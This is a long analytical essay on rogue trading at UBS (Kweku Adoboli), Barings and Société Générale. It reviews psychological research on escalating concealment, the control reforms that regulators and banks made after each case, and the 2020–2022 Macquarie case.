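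From July onwards, Adoboli was chasing losses. Keith described "larger and larger positions in a desperate attempt to recoup those losses", and the prosecutor, Sasha Wass, compared this to doubling, although she said that the trades were much more complex. The jump in June is harder to explain this way. Keith accepted that Adoboli had started trading beyond his limits to increase the bank's profits, and according to Adoboli's own e-mail, the losses on his bet against the market came in the middle of June or later. He told a lawyer for UBS that his colleagues had known of fake trades since May, so he may already have been in some trouble by then. But the evidence suggests that he went past $1 billion out of ambition, and then to nearly $12 billion because of his losses.

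The $11.8 billion was the size of Adoboli's position. Keith called it a "risk of losses", and some newspapers wrongly reported that Adoboli had been losing that much. Since he was betting on a rise, the bank could have lost the full amount only if share prices had fallen to zero. A fall of 10 per cent would have cost about $1.2 billion. The loss of $2.25 billion, which UBS established after closing the positions, was about a fifth of the peak exposure.

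### What the staff at UBS could see

The desk declared revenue of $9 million for all of 2010, $21 million for the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million by the second, though the FSA's wording leaves it unclear whether the last figure covers one quarter or two. Managers expected some increase after raising the limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits did. The positions the desk reported at the end of each day could not have earned so much, yet neither the managers nor Product Control, the team that validated profits, asked how it was making the money.

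One person, Greenidge, remarked on the large one-day profit that Adoboli reported in August. He wrote to Adoboli that it was "not possible" and that Adoboli must have "a book the size of a small planet". Greenidge no longer supervised the desk by then, and he told the court that he did not know its current limits.

UBS had moved the desk to a new division in April 2011, and the new supervisor, John DiBacco, worked in New York. Hughes testified that nobody had written the limits down before the move. Greenidge would ask about the position at the end of the day and tell Hughes to reduce it if it looked too risky. A more senior manager, Phil Allison, testified that controls had been tight, but that he wished the bank had "clearly written and documented" its limits.

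DiBacco set clear limits, but the desk visibly broke them four times between 23 June and 15 July. Adoboli told him about one of these breaches, a position of more than $200 million that had made $6 million. According to FINMA, the supervisor congratulated him first and only later reminded him that he needed permission. The FSA is a little less critical of the supervisor, noting that he made the rule clear and informed his own superior. Another time, Adoboli asked for permission himself. Nobody disciplined him for any of the four breaches or investigated them in detail, so he could reasonably have concluded that breaking a limit was acceptable if it made money. While he was admitting to positions in the hundreds of millions, he was also hiding more than a billion.

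The Supervisory Control Portal, the main improvement since the 2008 review, helped little. Its reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades still went to Greenidge in London, who acknowledged them although he was no longer responsible for the desk. For futures, where most of the losses arose, the reports did not work until 26 August. From then on, the system sent them only to the traders on the desk, so Adoboli received the warnings about his own trades.

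The Operations Division, which reconciled the records, found breaks, and from June the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion. But its staff thought their job was to help traders clear breaks rather than question them, and some in the middle office hoped to become traders. The desk also had a reputation for untidy bookkeeping, so junior staff expected breaks from it. One false internal trade appeared as an exception on the daily reconciliation from mid-July until August. A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation, and Adoboli then reversed the trade.

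The warnings came faster in August. On the 8th, the day Adoboli's exposure peaked, the desk's managers learned of breaks from futures he was late in booking. DiBacco told Operations that Adoboli would enter the futures that day, but did not ask him how the breaks had arisen. On the 19th DiBacco heard about the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some new ETF trades and had used the futures to stand in for them. His managers treated this false hedge as a lapse in paperwork. They told him in writing that it was unacceptable, but nobody checked whether the ETF trades existed.

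Meanwhile the trading systems were showing a loss of about $1 billion, and Adoboli persuaded Product Control that it was a booking error. The team could suspend a profit or loss, leaving it out of the reported result until someone corrected the underlying entry. During August he requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 70 per cent of the final loss if the requests did not overlap. A junior product controller did not adequately challenge the requests or refer them to a superior, and until 18 August the daily profit report did not list suspensions separately. Unlike the managers of Barings in London, the staff at UBS could see much of the loss, but they left it out of the reported result at Adoboli's request.

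The check of the July accounts revealed a break of 209 million Swiss francs from the desk, and the break was still open when the deadline for clearing it passed on 11 August. The Finance London Operational Risk Committee discussed it on 24 August and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break himself a week later, and Operations confirmed on 1 September that the positions were flat.

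William Steward, an accountant at UBS, questioned Adoboli repeatedly by telephone over about four weeks, and on 14 September asked for the names of the counterparties to the ETF trades. Adoboli could not name any. He left the office, saying he had a doctor's appointment, and an hour later sent Steward an e-mail with the subject "An explanation of my trades". The first thing he admitted was that the trades had no counterparty.

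### The trial

Adoboli did not dispute what he had done, but he denied that it was dishonest. He said that he had acted for the benefit of the bank, which he called his family. He also said that the other traders knew about the umbrella and did not object, and that senior managers encouraged him to take risks. BBC News' *UBS trader Kweku Adoboli tells court* reports an e-mail, allegedly from a former co-head of equities, saying that a trader finds his limits only by pushing until he gets "a slap on the back of the wrist". Adoboli said that he lost control when managers pressed him to switch from betting on a fall in the market to betting on a rise.

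Some of this is true. The other traders on the desk did know about hidden profits, and Keith did not doubt that someone had persuaded Adoboli to bet on a rise against his own judgement. But Adoboli also told the court that "there were no secrets", which contradicts his own e-mail. In it he wrote that nobody else had been aware of the trades because he had described them falsely to his team, the support staff and DiBacco. Hughes believed that no manager above him knew of the umbrella. He had his own conduct to excuse, but he gained nothing obvious by protecting his managers. As at Société Générale, the managers knew that their trader broke limits, but there is no good evidence that they knew by how much.

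The jury convicted Adoboli on 20 November 2012 of two counts of fraud by abuse of position. One count covered the trading that produced the loss, and the other covered an earlier period in which no loss could be proved. He received seven years for the first and four for the second, to be served together. Keith called the unhedged trading "fraudulent from the outset" because of the earlier conviction. BBC News' *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* reports that the jurors agreed unanimously on the later fraud before Keith told them he would accept a majority of nine to one. They convicted on the earlier fraud only by majority, so at least one juror was not persuaded that Adoboli had been dishonest in that period.

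A person can commit fraud by dishonestly exposing someone else to a risk of loss, as Adoboli's solicitors, Bark & Co (2012), explain. Keith was sure that the jury had convicted Adoboli of the later fraud on this basis, because Adoboli knew that his trading would inevitably expose the bank to huge losses. Keith therefore did not mean by "fraudulent" that Adoboli had intended a loss, since a trader can defraud his employer while hoping to make money for it.

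Fortado reported for Bloomberg that the jury acquitted Adoboli of four counts of false accounting, which concerned the fake hedges and the profits he kept off the books. The acquittals look odd because he admitted making the entries. Bark & Co take them to mean that he was acting for the bank and was not driven by greed or reputation. Keith, more narrowly, suspected that the jurors were not sure Adoboli had made the entries mainly for his own financial gain, and he warned that the verdicts did not imply the entries might have been honest. Jurors give no reasons, so both readings are guesses, but Keith's fits better with the two convictions.

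Keith cited Adoboli's personal trading as a sign of his tendency to gamble. Shirbon reports in *Court told of UBS "rogue trader" spread-betting losses* that Adoboli lost £123,000 on a spread-betting account in his last year at UBS, although the bank had banned the practice and he had already been in trouble over it. He was also making payments to payday lenders, after a year in which he earned £360,000.

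In 2014, three judges refused Adoboli permission to appeal against his conviction, and one of them, Sir Brian Leveson, called the case against him "overwhelming" (The Independent, *Rogue trader Kweku Adoboli sentenced to prison loses appeal bid*).

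## Why small breaches grow: explanations and experiments

None of the three cases entirely fits the common account of rogue trading, in which a trader hides a small breach, loses money and makes larger and larger bets to win it back.

| | Leeson | Kerviel | Adoboli |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known breach | Unauthorised trades from July 1992, which lost about £3 million in three months | An unhedged position of about €10 million in July 2005 | A $400,000 loss in October 2008, according to prosecutors |
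| Likely motive | To look like a star trader | Money and his career | Profits for UBS, with pay and promotion second |
| What he hid at first | Losses | Gains | A loss, and later gains |
| Early success | Probably won back his losses in mid-1993 | Gains in 2005 and 2006 | A hidden reserve of perhaps $40 million by the end of 2010 |
| When his positions grew fastest | After the Kobe earthquake in January 1995 | Early 2007, and again in January 2008 | The last week of June 2011 |
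| His hidden result at that point | A loss of over £200 million | Close to zero, then a gain of €1.5 billion | Unclear |

The three men's cases differ more in how they began than in how they developed. All three men falsified their bank's records within months of the first known breach, then had a period of success that the common account leaves out, and ended by adding to a position that was already losing.

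Losses also explain only part of the growth. Kerviel's hidden position grew about fortyfold between August 2006 and March 2007, when he was roughly breaking even. It then grew about fivefold by July, while he was losing €2.2 billion. Adoboli's exposure grew almost fiftyfold in the last week of June 2011, apparently out of ambition, and eightfold over the next five weeks as he chased his losses. Both men were far beyond their limits before they became desperate, although the later growth was much larger in money and caused most of the damage.

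In *Accounting for Greed*, Krawiec (2000) describes a case that fits the common account more closely. Toshihide Iguchi traded American government bonds in New York for the Japanese bank Daiwa. He lost $50,000 on a trade in 1983 and hid the loss. By 1995 he had made 30,000 unauthorised trades to recover the money, and the loss had grown to $1.1 billion, more than doubling every year on average.

### Betting to get back to zero

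In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people made a hypothetical choice between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger average loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92 per cent of them chose it. When the sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with a value function, the S-shaped curve that Armstrong and Brigo later applied to traders. It measures every outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what the person had at the start. In their 1992 version, estimated from 25 students' choices, a gain of x is valued at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. The factor of 2.25 reflects loss aversion, meaning a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The exponent of 0.88 means that each further pound matters a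 little less than the one before.

Suppose a trader has lost £100,000. He can confess, or make an even bet that will either clear the loss or double it. In thousands of pounds, the two choices are worth:

- Confess: −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129
- Bet: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.25 × 200^0.88) = −119

The trader bets, and would do so even if his chance of winning were only 46 per cent, because losing the second £100,000 hurts less than losing the first. Loss aversion does not affect his choice, since the factor of 2.25 multiplies both results. Krawiec, like many writers, uses "loss averse" for the whole pattern.

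On these estimates, the temptation is fairly weak, because the trader would refuse the bet if he had a 40 per cent chance of winning. A trader who expects the same punishment however much he loses would accept far worse odds, so his incentives may matter more than the shape of this curve.

The trader's choice also depends on his reference point. If he had accepted his loss and counted from where he now stood, the same bet would offer a gain worth 58 against a loss worth 129, and he would refuse it. Concealment may prevent him from ever accepting the loss. The economist Alex Imas, in *The Realization Effect* (2016), found that people took more risk after a loss that existed only on paper, but less once they had settled it. A bank settles a loss in this sense by booking it, but losses hidden in account 88888 stayed open.

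Professional traders show a similar tendency. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) studied bond futures traders in Chicago and found that they regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon to recover from a losing morning. These traders were using real money and had no need to hide anything.

This explanation fits Leeson after October 1993, Kerviel in the spring of 2007 and Adoboli from July 2011. It doesn't fit Kerviel in January 2008, when he was €1.5 billion ahead. According to the value function, people are cautious with gains, so we would expect him to have kept the money. Krawiec points to experiments in which people took more risk with "house money", meaning money they had just won. Kerviel's talk of a "mattress" sounds like this, but a fall of about 3 per cent in a €49 billion position was enough to erase the €1.5 billion.

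BBC's *The psychology of the rogue trader*, written by a former investment bank employee, offers a biological explanation. It quotes John Coates, a trader turned researcher, who believes that winning raises traders' hormone levels and makes them reckless, and that they usually suffer ruinous losses after a long winning streak. The streak is weak evidence for the role of hormones, because anyone who doubles his bets after losses will probably have a long run of success before he fails. And if both losses and gains make traders bet more, psychology can explain any large bet afterwards but cannot predict who will make one.

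### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The idea comes from an experiment in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), which asked about 240 business students to imagine running the finances of a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for product development, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or continued to lose money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

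Students who had picked a division that failed gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division received between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people spend more on a failure when it is their own, to justify their first decision.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it (p = 0.83 for the effect of responsibility, and p = 0.70 for the combination of responsibility and failure on which Staw's claim depends). This is a serious failure to replicate, with a sample 50% larger than Staw's. But Białek and his colleagues left out the short written justification that Staw had requested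 from the students who made the first choice. If people escalate to justify themselves, that step may have mattered.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose design the researchers registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021) used experimental economics methods in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. This situation is closer to a trader's than Staw's imaginary company is.

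The wider literature is more favourable to the sunk-cost effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 samples from studies of sunk costs, which are costs that nobody can recover. People who had already spent more had a stronger tendency to continue, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. In the 62 samples that concerned putting further money into a project, the average was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. With an effect of 0.44, a random person with high sunk costs would be keener to continue than a random person with low or no sunk costs about 62 per cent of the time.

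This is a moderate effect, and it varied widely between studies. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take about 75 unpublished studies with no effect to reduce the figure for projects to 0.2. Two of their other results are relevant to traders. Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people, and the effect on projects was stronger when a long time had passed between the first decision and the next. A trader's commitment to a concealment may therefore not weaken over two or three years.

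However, the meta-analysis does not support Staw's own claim, because sunk costs and personal responsibility are different things. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compares many causes of escalation, of which sunk costs are only one. Responsibility may lead to escalation partly by distorting how people read the evidence. In experiments by Schultze (2012) and others, participants who had started a project judged later information too favourably, which partly explained their willingness to reinvest. Leeson admitted to a similar bias when he told Frost that he remembered his good days more easily than the others.

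All these experiments concern people who spend openly. If Leeson had reported his position in early January 1995, his managers would probably have closed it, even if he wanted to keep it. Escalation can explain why a trader wants to continue, but he also needs a way to keep others from stopping him.

### Do small lies lead to larger ones?

A trader who hides a position has to keep lying, and the lying might become easier. The management researchers David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Participants solved problems over three rounds and could overstate their scores for money. One group could earn 25 cents for each problem in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group could profit by cheating only in the third round, also at $2.50 a problem. In that round about 60 per cent of the first group cheated, against about 30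 per cent of the second. Welsh and his colleagues think people who begin with small offences find excuses for them, then apply the same excuses to larger ones.

The difference is large, but it may have a simpler cause. The first group had cheated twice without consequence, so its members may have learned that nobody was checking. This would still be relevant to rogue traders, because each month that account 88888 went unnoticed gave Leeson more reason to think it would stay unnoticed.

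In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues looked for a change in the brain. They showed 80 people pictures of a glass jar of pennies and asked them to advise a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money it held. In some rounds the participant earned more if the partner guessed too high. Exaggerations grew during the experiment when they benefited the participant, but not when they benefited only the partner.

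Garrett and his colleagues scanned 25 of the participants. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded less to the lies as the experiment went on, and a sharper drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Twenty-five people is a small sample for such a claim, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt. The participants also faced no punishment, so the experiment cannot show whether people get used to the fear of being caught.

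Other experiments contradict the idea of a gradual slope. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues ran four experiments with a bribery game. Players were more likely to commit severe corruption if they could do so immediately than if they had first gone through a minor form. One serious offence may be easier to excuse than a long series. Adoboli's jump in June 2011, after more than two quiet years, looks more like this sudden kind of corruption than a slope, though Kerviel escalated fairly gradually from 2005 to early 2007.

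This literature requires care because one of its best-known results relied on fabricated data. London Business School's *Risky business*, an article about Adoboli, interviews the psychologist Lisa Shu about why traders break the rules. Shu recommends having people sign forms at the top instead of the bottom, which she says makes them more honest. Her evidence was a 2012 paper she wrote with four colleagues. In 2020 the five, with others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment on car insurance. Dan Ariely, one of the five, also co-wrote Garrett's paper, but the retraction does not count directly against that paper because it used different data, which Garrett's team collected at University College London.

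Shu's other suggestions do not depend on that paper. One is that people consider the risk of being caught separately for each lie and never add up the risks. Kerviel entered 947 fictitious trades to offset real positions. If each had carried a separate 0.5 per cent chance of exposing him, his chance of avoiding detection on all of them would have been less than 1 per cent. A trader who thinks only about today's entry can therefore mistake near-certain exposure for a small risk. But Kerviel avoided detection on nearly all of his entries, so the chance of exposure per entry was probably much lower than 0.5 per cent, and he may have judged it quite well.

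### How a false figure grows by itself

In *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (2012), Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman examined 49 companies that the American securities regulator had accused of misstating their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, the first misstatement met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, it was optimistic but not necessarily deliberate. When the optimistic figures failed to come true, the executives had to choose between admitting the error and misstating the accounts on purpose. Overconfident executives were more likely to face this choice.

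An invented example shows why the misstatements grow. A company really earns 90 a year but reports 100, because it counts 10 of next year's sales too early. Those sales are then missing from the following year:

| Year | Real profit | Already counted last year | Left to report | Overstatement needed to report 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
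| 4 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The lie is four times as large after four years, although the executives have only tried to report the same profit every year and have not become greedier or less honest. Leeson had a similar problem. Barings expected him to keep earning arbitrage profits that did not exist, so each month of false profits added to the loss in account 88888, though only a small part of the loss came from this.

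This explanation for growth assumes less about the trader's character than any of the others. It requires only that he has reported something untrue and that others now expect him to live up to it. It fits Kerviel's early years poorly because he was hiding gains, which would have helped him meet expectations.

### The trader or the bank

Krawiec puts most of the responsibility on banks. She notes that traders typically received 10 to 12 per cent of their net profits as a bonus. A trader gains a great deal if a large bet succeeds. If it fails, he may lose his job, but he might have lost it for mediocre results anyway. His managers share in the profits, so in her view they knowingly let successful traders exceed their risk limits. They also supervise these traders less closely, which makes it easier for the traders to take the risks that sustain their success.

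She argues that banks could stop nearly all rogue trading but do not think it worthwhile, because they would have to pay for the checks and change a culture of greed, risk-taking and independence that also produces their honest profits. After large trading losses in 1994, the American firm Salomon Brothers began giving employees up to half their pay in shares they could not sell for five years. It lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later abandoned the plan.

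Krawiec finds it harder to explain why managers would let a trader hide losses, and turns to escalation of commitment. She suggests that the money Barings had spent on recruiting and training Leeson helped to blind its managers to what he was doing. The cost of training one clerk seems a weak reason to send him hundreds of millions of pounds, and the profits managers thought he was making are a more obvious one.

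The cases support Krawiec's claim that managers tolerate breaches they can see. Kerviel's first manager tolerated his intraday bets, and Adoboli's supervisor congratulated him on a profit from a position far above the limit. But Krawiec also thinks some managers' claims of ignorance are so implausible that they must have cooperated in at least some of the gambles. The inquiries at Société Générale and UBS found no good evidence that managers knew of the giant hidden positions. In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), Krawiec makes the more defensible claim that banks such as Société Générale chose to ignore warning signs while profits were high.

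Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch (2017), in *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading*, use control balance theory to try to explain rogue trading in terms of both the trader and his surroundings. The criminologist Charles Tittle developed the theory to explain deviant behaviour in general. It compares the control a person exercises with the control others exercise over him. People with a deficit, who are controlled more than they control, tend towards predatory crimes such as robbery, while people with a surplus tend towards offences that exploit their position, including many white-collar crimes.

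Hunt and Topalli (2019), in *To Control or Be Controlled*, tested the theory on the sales side of a financial services company and found some support for it. A surplus of control predicted some offences of the second kind, and a deficit explained some of the first kind. The size of the imbalance mattered as well as its direction.

Leeson fits the theory well because he ran both the trading and the settlements in Singapore, thousands of miles from his superiors. Kerviel is harder to classify. As a junior trader with a limit, a manager and a whole department to check his trades, he seems to have had a deficit, but in practice he could cancel a trade before anyone confirmed it, which suggests a surplus. If we can decide which it was only after learning what he did, the theory describes his case without explaining it. The theory also has to explain why other traders with the same access did not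 do the same.

That objection applies to every explanation based on incentives or culture. Many traders work for large bonuses under managers who want profits, and few hide billions. Société Générale searched for others like Kerviel and found none.

The UBS case comes closest to a controlled comparison. John Hughes sat beside Adoboli, had the same supervisors and helped hide the umbrella, but nobody has shown that he built enormous hidden positions himself. The desk's habits can explain why both traders accepted a small deception, but not why only Adoboli went on to an exposure of $11.8 billion. His appetite for gambling is the likelier cause of that.

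The same reasoning limits how much we can blame on a bank's carelessness. After Adoboli's arrest, GlobalCapital's *Technology can’t beat fraud — but sceptical vigilance can reduce it* argued that neither UBS nor Société Générale had been unusually sloppy, and reported that many bankers privately admitted, "There but for the grace of God go we." Bankers have an interest in believing this, but if they were right, plenty of banks had similar weaknesses and no famous rogue trader. A disaster seems to require a willing trader, a gap in the checks and a market that turns against him at the wrong time.

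Rafeld's *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading* (2018) also covers cases in which traders broke the rules together, sometimes with their supervisors, including one at National Australia Bank. Individual character is a less convincing explanation when a group takes part.

### The breaches nobody hears about

Suppose that 1,000 traders each hide a small breach. Their banks catch 500 of them within weeks, another 480 win the money back and stop, and 20 continue until they lose a fortune. The newspapers report only those 20. Anyone who studies the reported cases will find that every breach began small and grew, although only 2 per cent of the small breaches did. If 200 traders had continued, the figure would have been 20 per cent, but each reported case would look the same.

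Krawiec acknowledges in a footnote that only the losses become public, so there are presumably many successful rogue traders nobody has heard of. The arithmetic supports her, since most people who double their bets to win back a loss succeed for a while. The former bank employee who wrote for the BBC knew of two minor cases that never became public, and wondered how many lucky traders had escaped notice.

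No one seems to have counted concealed breaches from the start and followed them to see how many grew. What evidence there is comes in fragments. Around the time of Kerviel's exposure, several other banks and brokers disclosed losses that Krawiec lists under rogue trading:

| Firm | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | $18 million |
| Morgan Stanley | $120 million |
| MF Global | $141.5 million |
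| Crédit Agricole | €250 million |
| Caisse d'Epargne | €600 million |
| Credit Suisse | 2.86 billion Swiss francs |

Most of these were far smaller than Kerviel's loss, so hidden trading can evidently come to light before it threatens a bank. Krawiec attributes the wave of discoveries to the turmoil that spread from the American mortgage market and exposed positions traders had hidden. If so, some of those positions might have stayed hidden in a calmer year, and the number of cases banks discover depends partly on market conditions.

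An older episode gives reason to doubt that one false entry usually leads to a catastrophe. In August 1991 Salomon Brothers discovered that one of its traders had submitted false bids for government bonds. The American securities regulator then investigated other firms. Its chairman, Richard Breeden, reported that false statements and phantom records were "nearly universal", with virtually every firm involved. Very few of those firms collapsed because of a rogue trader. The comparison is imperfect, because a false record of this kind need not hide a position that can lose money.

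Selection also affects which features the famous cases share. A trader who loses heavily in his first month will probably be caught, so those who last for years must have had some early success. Their early success may therefore not be evidence that success makes people reckless.

The warning signs are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel, but we can't tell how obvious the problem was without knowing how many alerts an honest trader on a busy desk produced in the same period. The bank missed something obvious if the usual number was two, but if it was fifty, its staff had a much harder job than it appears from the inquiry.

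## What banks changed, and what later cases show

After each of the three cases, regulators mainly tried to make unauthorised trades harder to hide. They did less about traders' temperaments, because nobody could reliably identify the few who would ruin a bank.

### What regulators asked for

The Reserve Bank of Australia lists five lessons that the British inquiry into Barings drew for managers. Managers should understand the businesses they run, make someone clearly responsible for each one, separate conflicting duties, set up independent risk management, and quickly fix the weaknesses that auditors find. None of these lessons was new. The inquiry blamed the collapse mainly on people at Barings who had not done their jobs, and it saw no reason for wholesale changes to British banking law.

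Separating trading from settlement dealt with the most obvious failure, which was that Leeson could tell his settlements staff to enter a false price. Kerviel and Adoboli worked in banks that had separated the two, so they had to deceive people who did not report to them. This took more effort, but both kept up the deception for about as long as Leeson had.

Société Générale announced Kerviel's loss on 24 January 2008. Within weeks, the FSA had spoken informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London, and in March it published its advice in issue 25 of its newsletter, *Market Watch*. Much of the advice addressed what Kerviel had done. Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks* reports that the FSA wanted traders to take two weeks' continuous holiday, managers to be told about anyone with many cancelled or amended trades, and banks to take specific steps when staff moved from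 the back office to the front office. Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*, a summary for firms, said that most of them probably had such procedures already. But in a second newsletter that year, according to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, the FSA found that banks were improving but still had gaps in compulsory leave, access to computer systems, and checks on cancelled and corrected trades.

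The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the national regulators, followed in October 2010 with 17 principles. The Maltese regulator (MFSA) issued its version, *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities*, in 2011. It tells banks to reconcile changes in margin with the positions on their books and to keep records that can be used to trace every position and payment.

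CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) records banks' objections to parts of the draft. Banks said they could not routinely attribute margin calls to individual traders, although they should be able to trace one back after noticing an anomaly, and CEBS changed the wording to accommodate them. Tracing calls only after noticing an anomaly would have been little help at Société Générale, where one daily payment covered the whole investment bank and hid the anomaly. Planting an invented deal is the most direct way to find out whether anyone would catch a false trade, but banks objected to doing this regularly because they thought it could create risks of its own. CEBS replied that it had not meant to ask for this.

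CEBS's *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2010) gave national regulators until 30 June 2011 to put their principles into effect. By that date, Adoboli was hiding more than $1 billion from UBS.

After UBS, the emphasis moved to supervision and escalation, meaning that staff who notice a problem pass it to someone with the authority to act. UBS had been slow to act even when its own auditors reported a problem. In July 2011 they gave a "significant" rating to the bank's failure to decide who should check that the supervisors' alert system received complete data. According to the FSA, the deadline for deciding this was 31 December, but Adoboli confessed in September. UBS then began a large programme of repairs, and took back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from employees involved in the events.

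Georges Gamma, a UBS banker who helped investigate the fraud, says in finews.asia's *What Makes a Rogue Trader?* that a good supervisor who sits next to the traders makes it "immensely difficult" for them to keep up their lies. The UBS case only partly supports this. Adoboli's supervisor sat close to the desk until April 2011, and Adoboli hid trades from him for more than two years. But the amounts were much smaller then, and they grew out of control only after a supervisor in New York took over.

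### Two weeks away from the desk

Compulsory leave works because a trader has to keep updating or replacing most false entries to keep them hidden. For example, a trader who has invented a sale due to settle on Thursday can cancel it on Wednesday and enter another. If he is on leave that week, the payment fails to arrive and a colleague has to find out why.

The trader must also lose his access to the bank's systems, or he can do the upkeep from home. When banks warned that compulsory leave might conflict with national labour laws, CEBS suggested a "desk holiday", during which the trader stays at work but cannot use the front office's systems. (The FSA used the same phrase for a weaker measure, in which a colleague takes over valuing the trader's positions.)

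A trader can leave a false trade unattended during a fortnight's leave if it settles months later, and Adoboli used trades of this kind. A colleague who shares the secret can also maintain the deception while the trader is away. Annual leave also provides a check only once a year. Kerviel and Adoboli each built their largest positions within a few weeks, when leave was unlikely to fall. It was much more likely to expose their smaller deceptions in earlier years, when their banks could have dealt with them cheaply.

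Gamma says two weeks' leave is mandatory on most trading floors, but he also lists refusing it as a warning sign, so some traders can evidently still refuse.

### Asking the other party

To confirm a trade, a bank checks it against a record that the trader does not control. This record is the other party's version of the terms for a private deal, or the exchange's list of trades for a future. A fictitious trade fails the check as soon as somebody does it, so a rogue trader has to delay the check or find a type of trade that avoids it.

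Trades within the same bank are one such type. Banks told CEBS that they often had other controls for these trades, and CEBS amended the guidelines to allow for this. Kerviel and Adoboli had both hidden positions behind internal trades, so the exception's safety depends on how well those other controls work.

The guidelines also encourage affirmation, a quick check that a deal exists, which a bank can make before the full paperwork is ready. At Société Générale, a single telephone call of this kind established whether a deal existed, after eleven days of e-mails had failed to do so.

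A more basic limit of confirmation is that it shows only whether a trade is real. If a trader buys something he has no authority to buy, the seller will still confirm the trade.

### Adding up both sides of a hedge

A fictitious hedge defeats a net limit, but a gross limit adds the purchases and sales together at their full value. In this invented example, a desk has a net limit of €5 million and a gross limit of €50 million:

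| | Honest hedge | Small hidden position | Large hidden position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchase | €10 million | €10 million | €1 billion |
| Sale in the bank's records | €10 million, real | €10 million, fictitious | €1 billion, fictitious |
| Recorded net position | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Recorded gross position | €20 million | €20 million | €2 billion |
| Real exposure | €0 | €10 million | €1 billion |

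The desk is within its net limit in every column. The large hidden position breaches the gross limit, but the small one looks the same as an honest hedge. The gross limit still caps the damage, because a trader who has to invent a sale for every real purchase can hide at most €25 million. Kerviel's last position, with false trades to match, would have shown up as a gross position of nearly €100 billion on a desk whose net limit was €125 million.

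The cap on gross positions is only useful if it is fairly tight. Barings expected Leeson to hold huge offsetting positions in two cities, so any cap high enough for his official job would have left him plenty of room for unauthorized trades. The cap also misses trades that are not in the records, such as the real purchases that Adoboli entered late.

Banks told CEBS that controlling positions trader by trader was impractical because they recorded positions by product or portfolio. CEBS answered that rogue trading is usually the work of one person, and that banks should at least consider controls on individuals. MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010) summarised the final guidelines as requiring limits on how much each trader can buy and sell.

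### Macquarie, 2020 to 2022

The London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie had a daily reconciliation with the exchanges, a weekly report on cancelled and amended trades, and a team that checked traders' valuations. Travis Klein, a fairly junior trader in freight, iron ore, steel and coal derivatives, evaded all three controls for 20 months.

In June 2020, as Klein's losses were mounting, his supervisors told him to reduce the risk in his freight positions and take on no new risk for two weeks. Klein thought there was too little trading in the freight market to reduce the risk within days, though he accepted that he could have done it within weeks. He told the FCA that he felt he could not disappoint his supervisors. He therefore entered fictitious trades that made it look as though he had obeyed. At first these covered up a delay that he could probably have explained, but he went on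 entering them to hide his losses.

Klein's first false trades soon showed up as breaks, because the exchange had no record of them. That June, a member of the operations staff had suggested that giving a trade a future clearing date would keep it out of the reconciliation. From late July, he dated his false trades a day or more ahead and kept moving the date.

Every change of date counted as an amendment, so the weekly report should have exposed Klein. But until May 2021 its summary left out futures cleared through an exchange. After that, the system automatically marked them as explained, because the daily reconciliation was assumed to cover them. The reconciliation left out any trade with a future clearing date, so neither check caught his trades.

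Klein accounted for 70 per cent of the cancelled, amended and backdated entries on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021 (9,269 of 13,311). This made him an obvious outlier compared with his honest colleagues, a comparison that is missing for Kerviel's 74 alerts. Klein's supervisors did not see the pattern because they received thousands of lines of data each week with no analysis of who had generated them.

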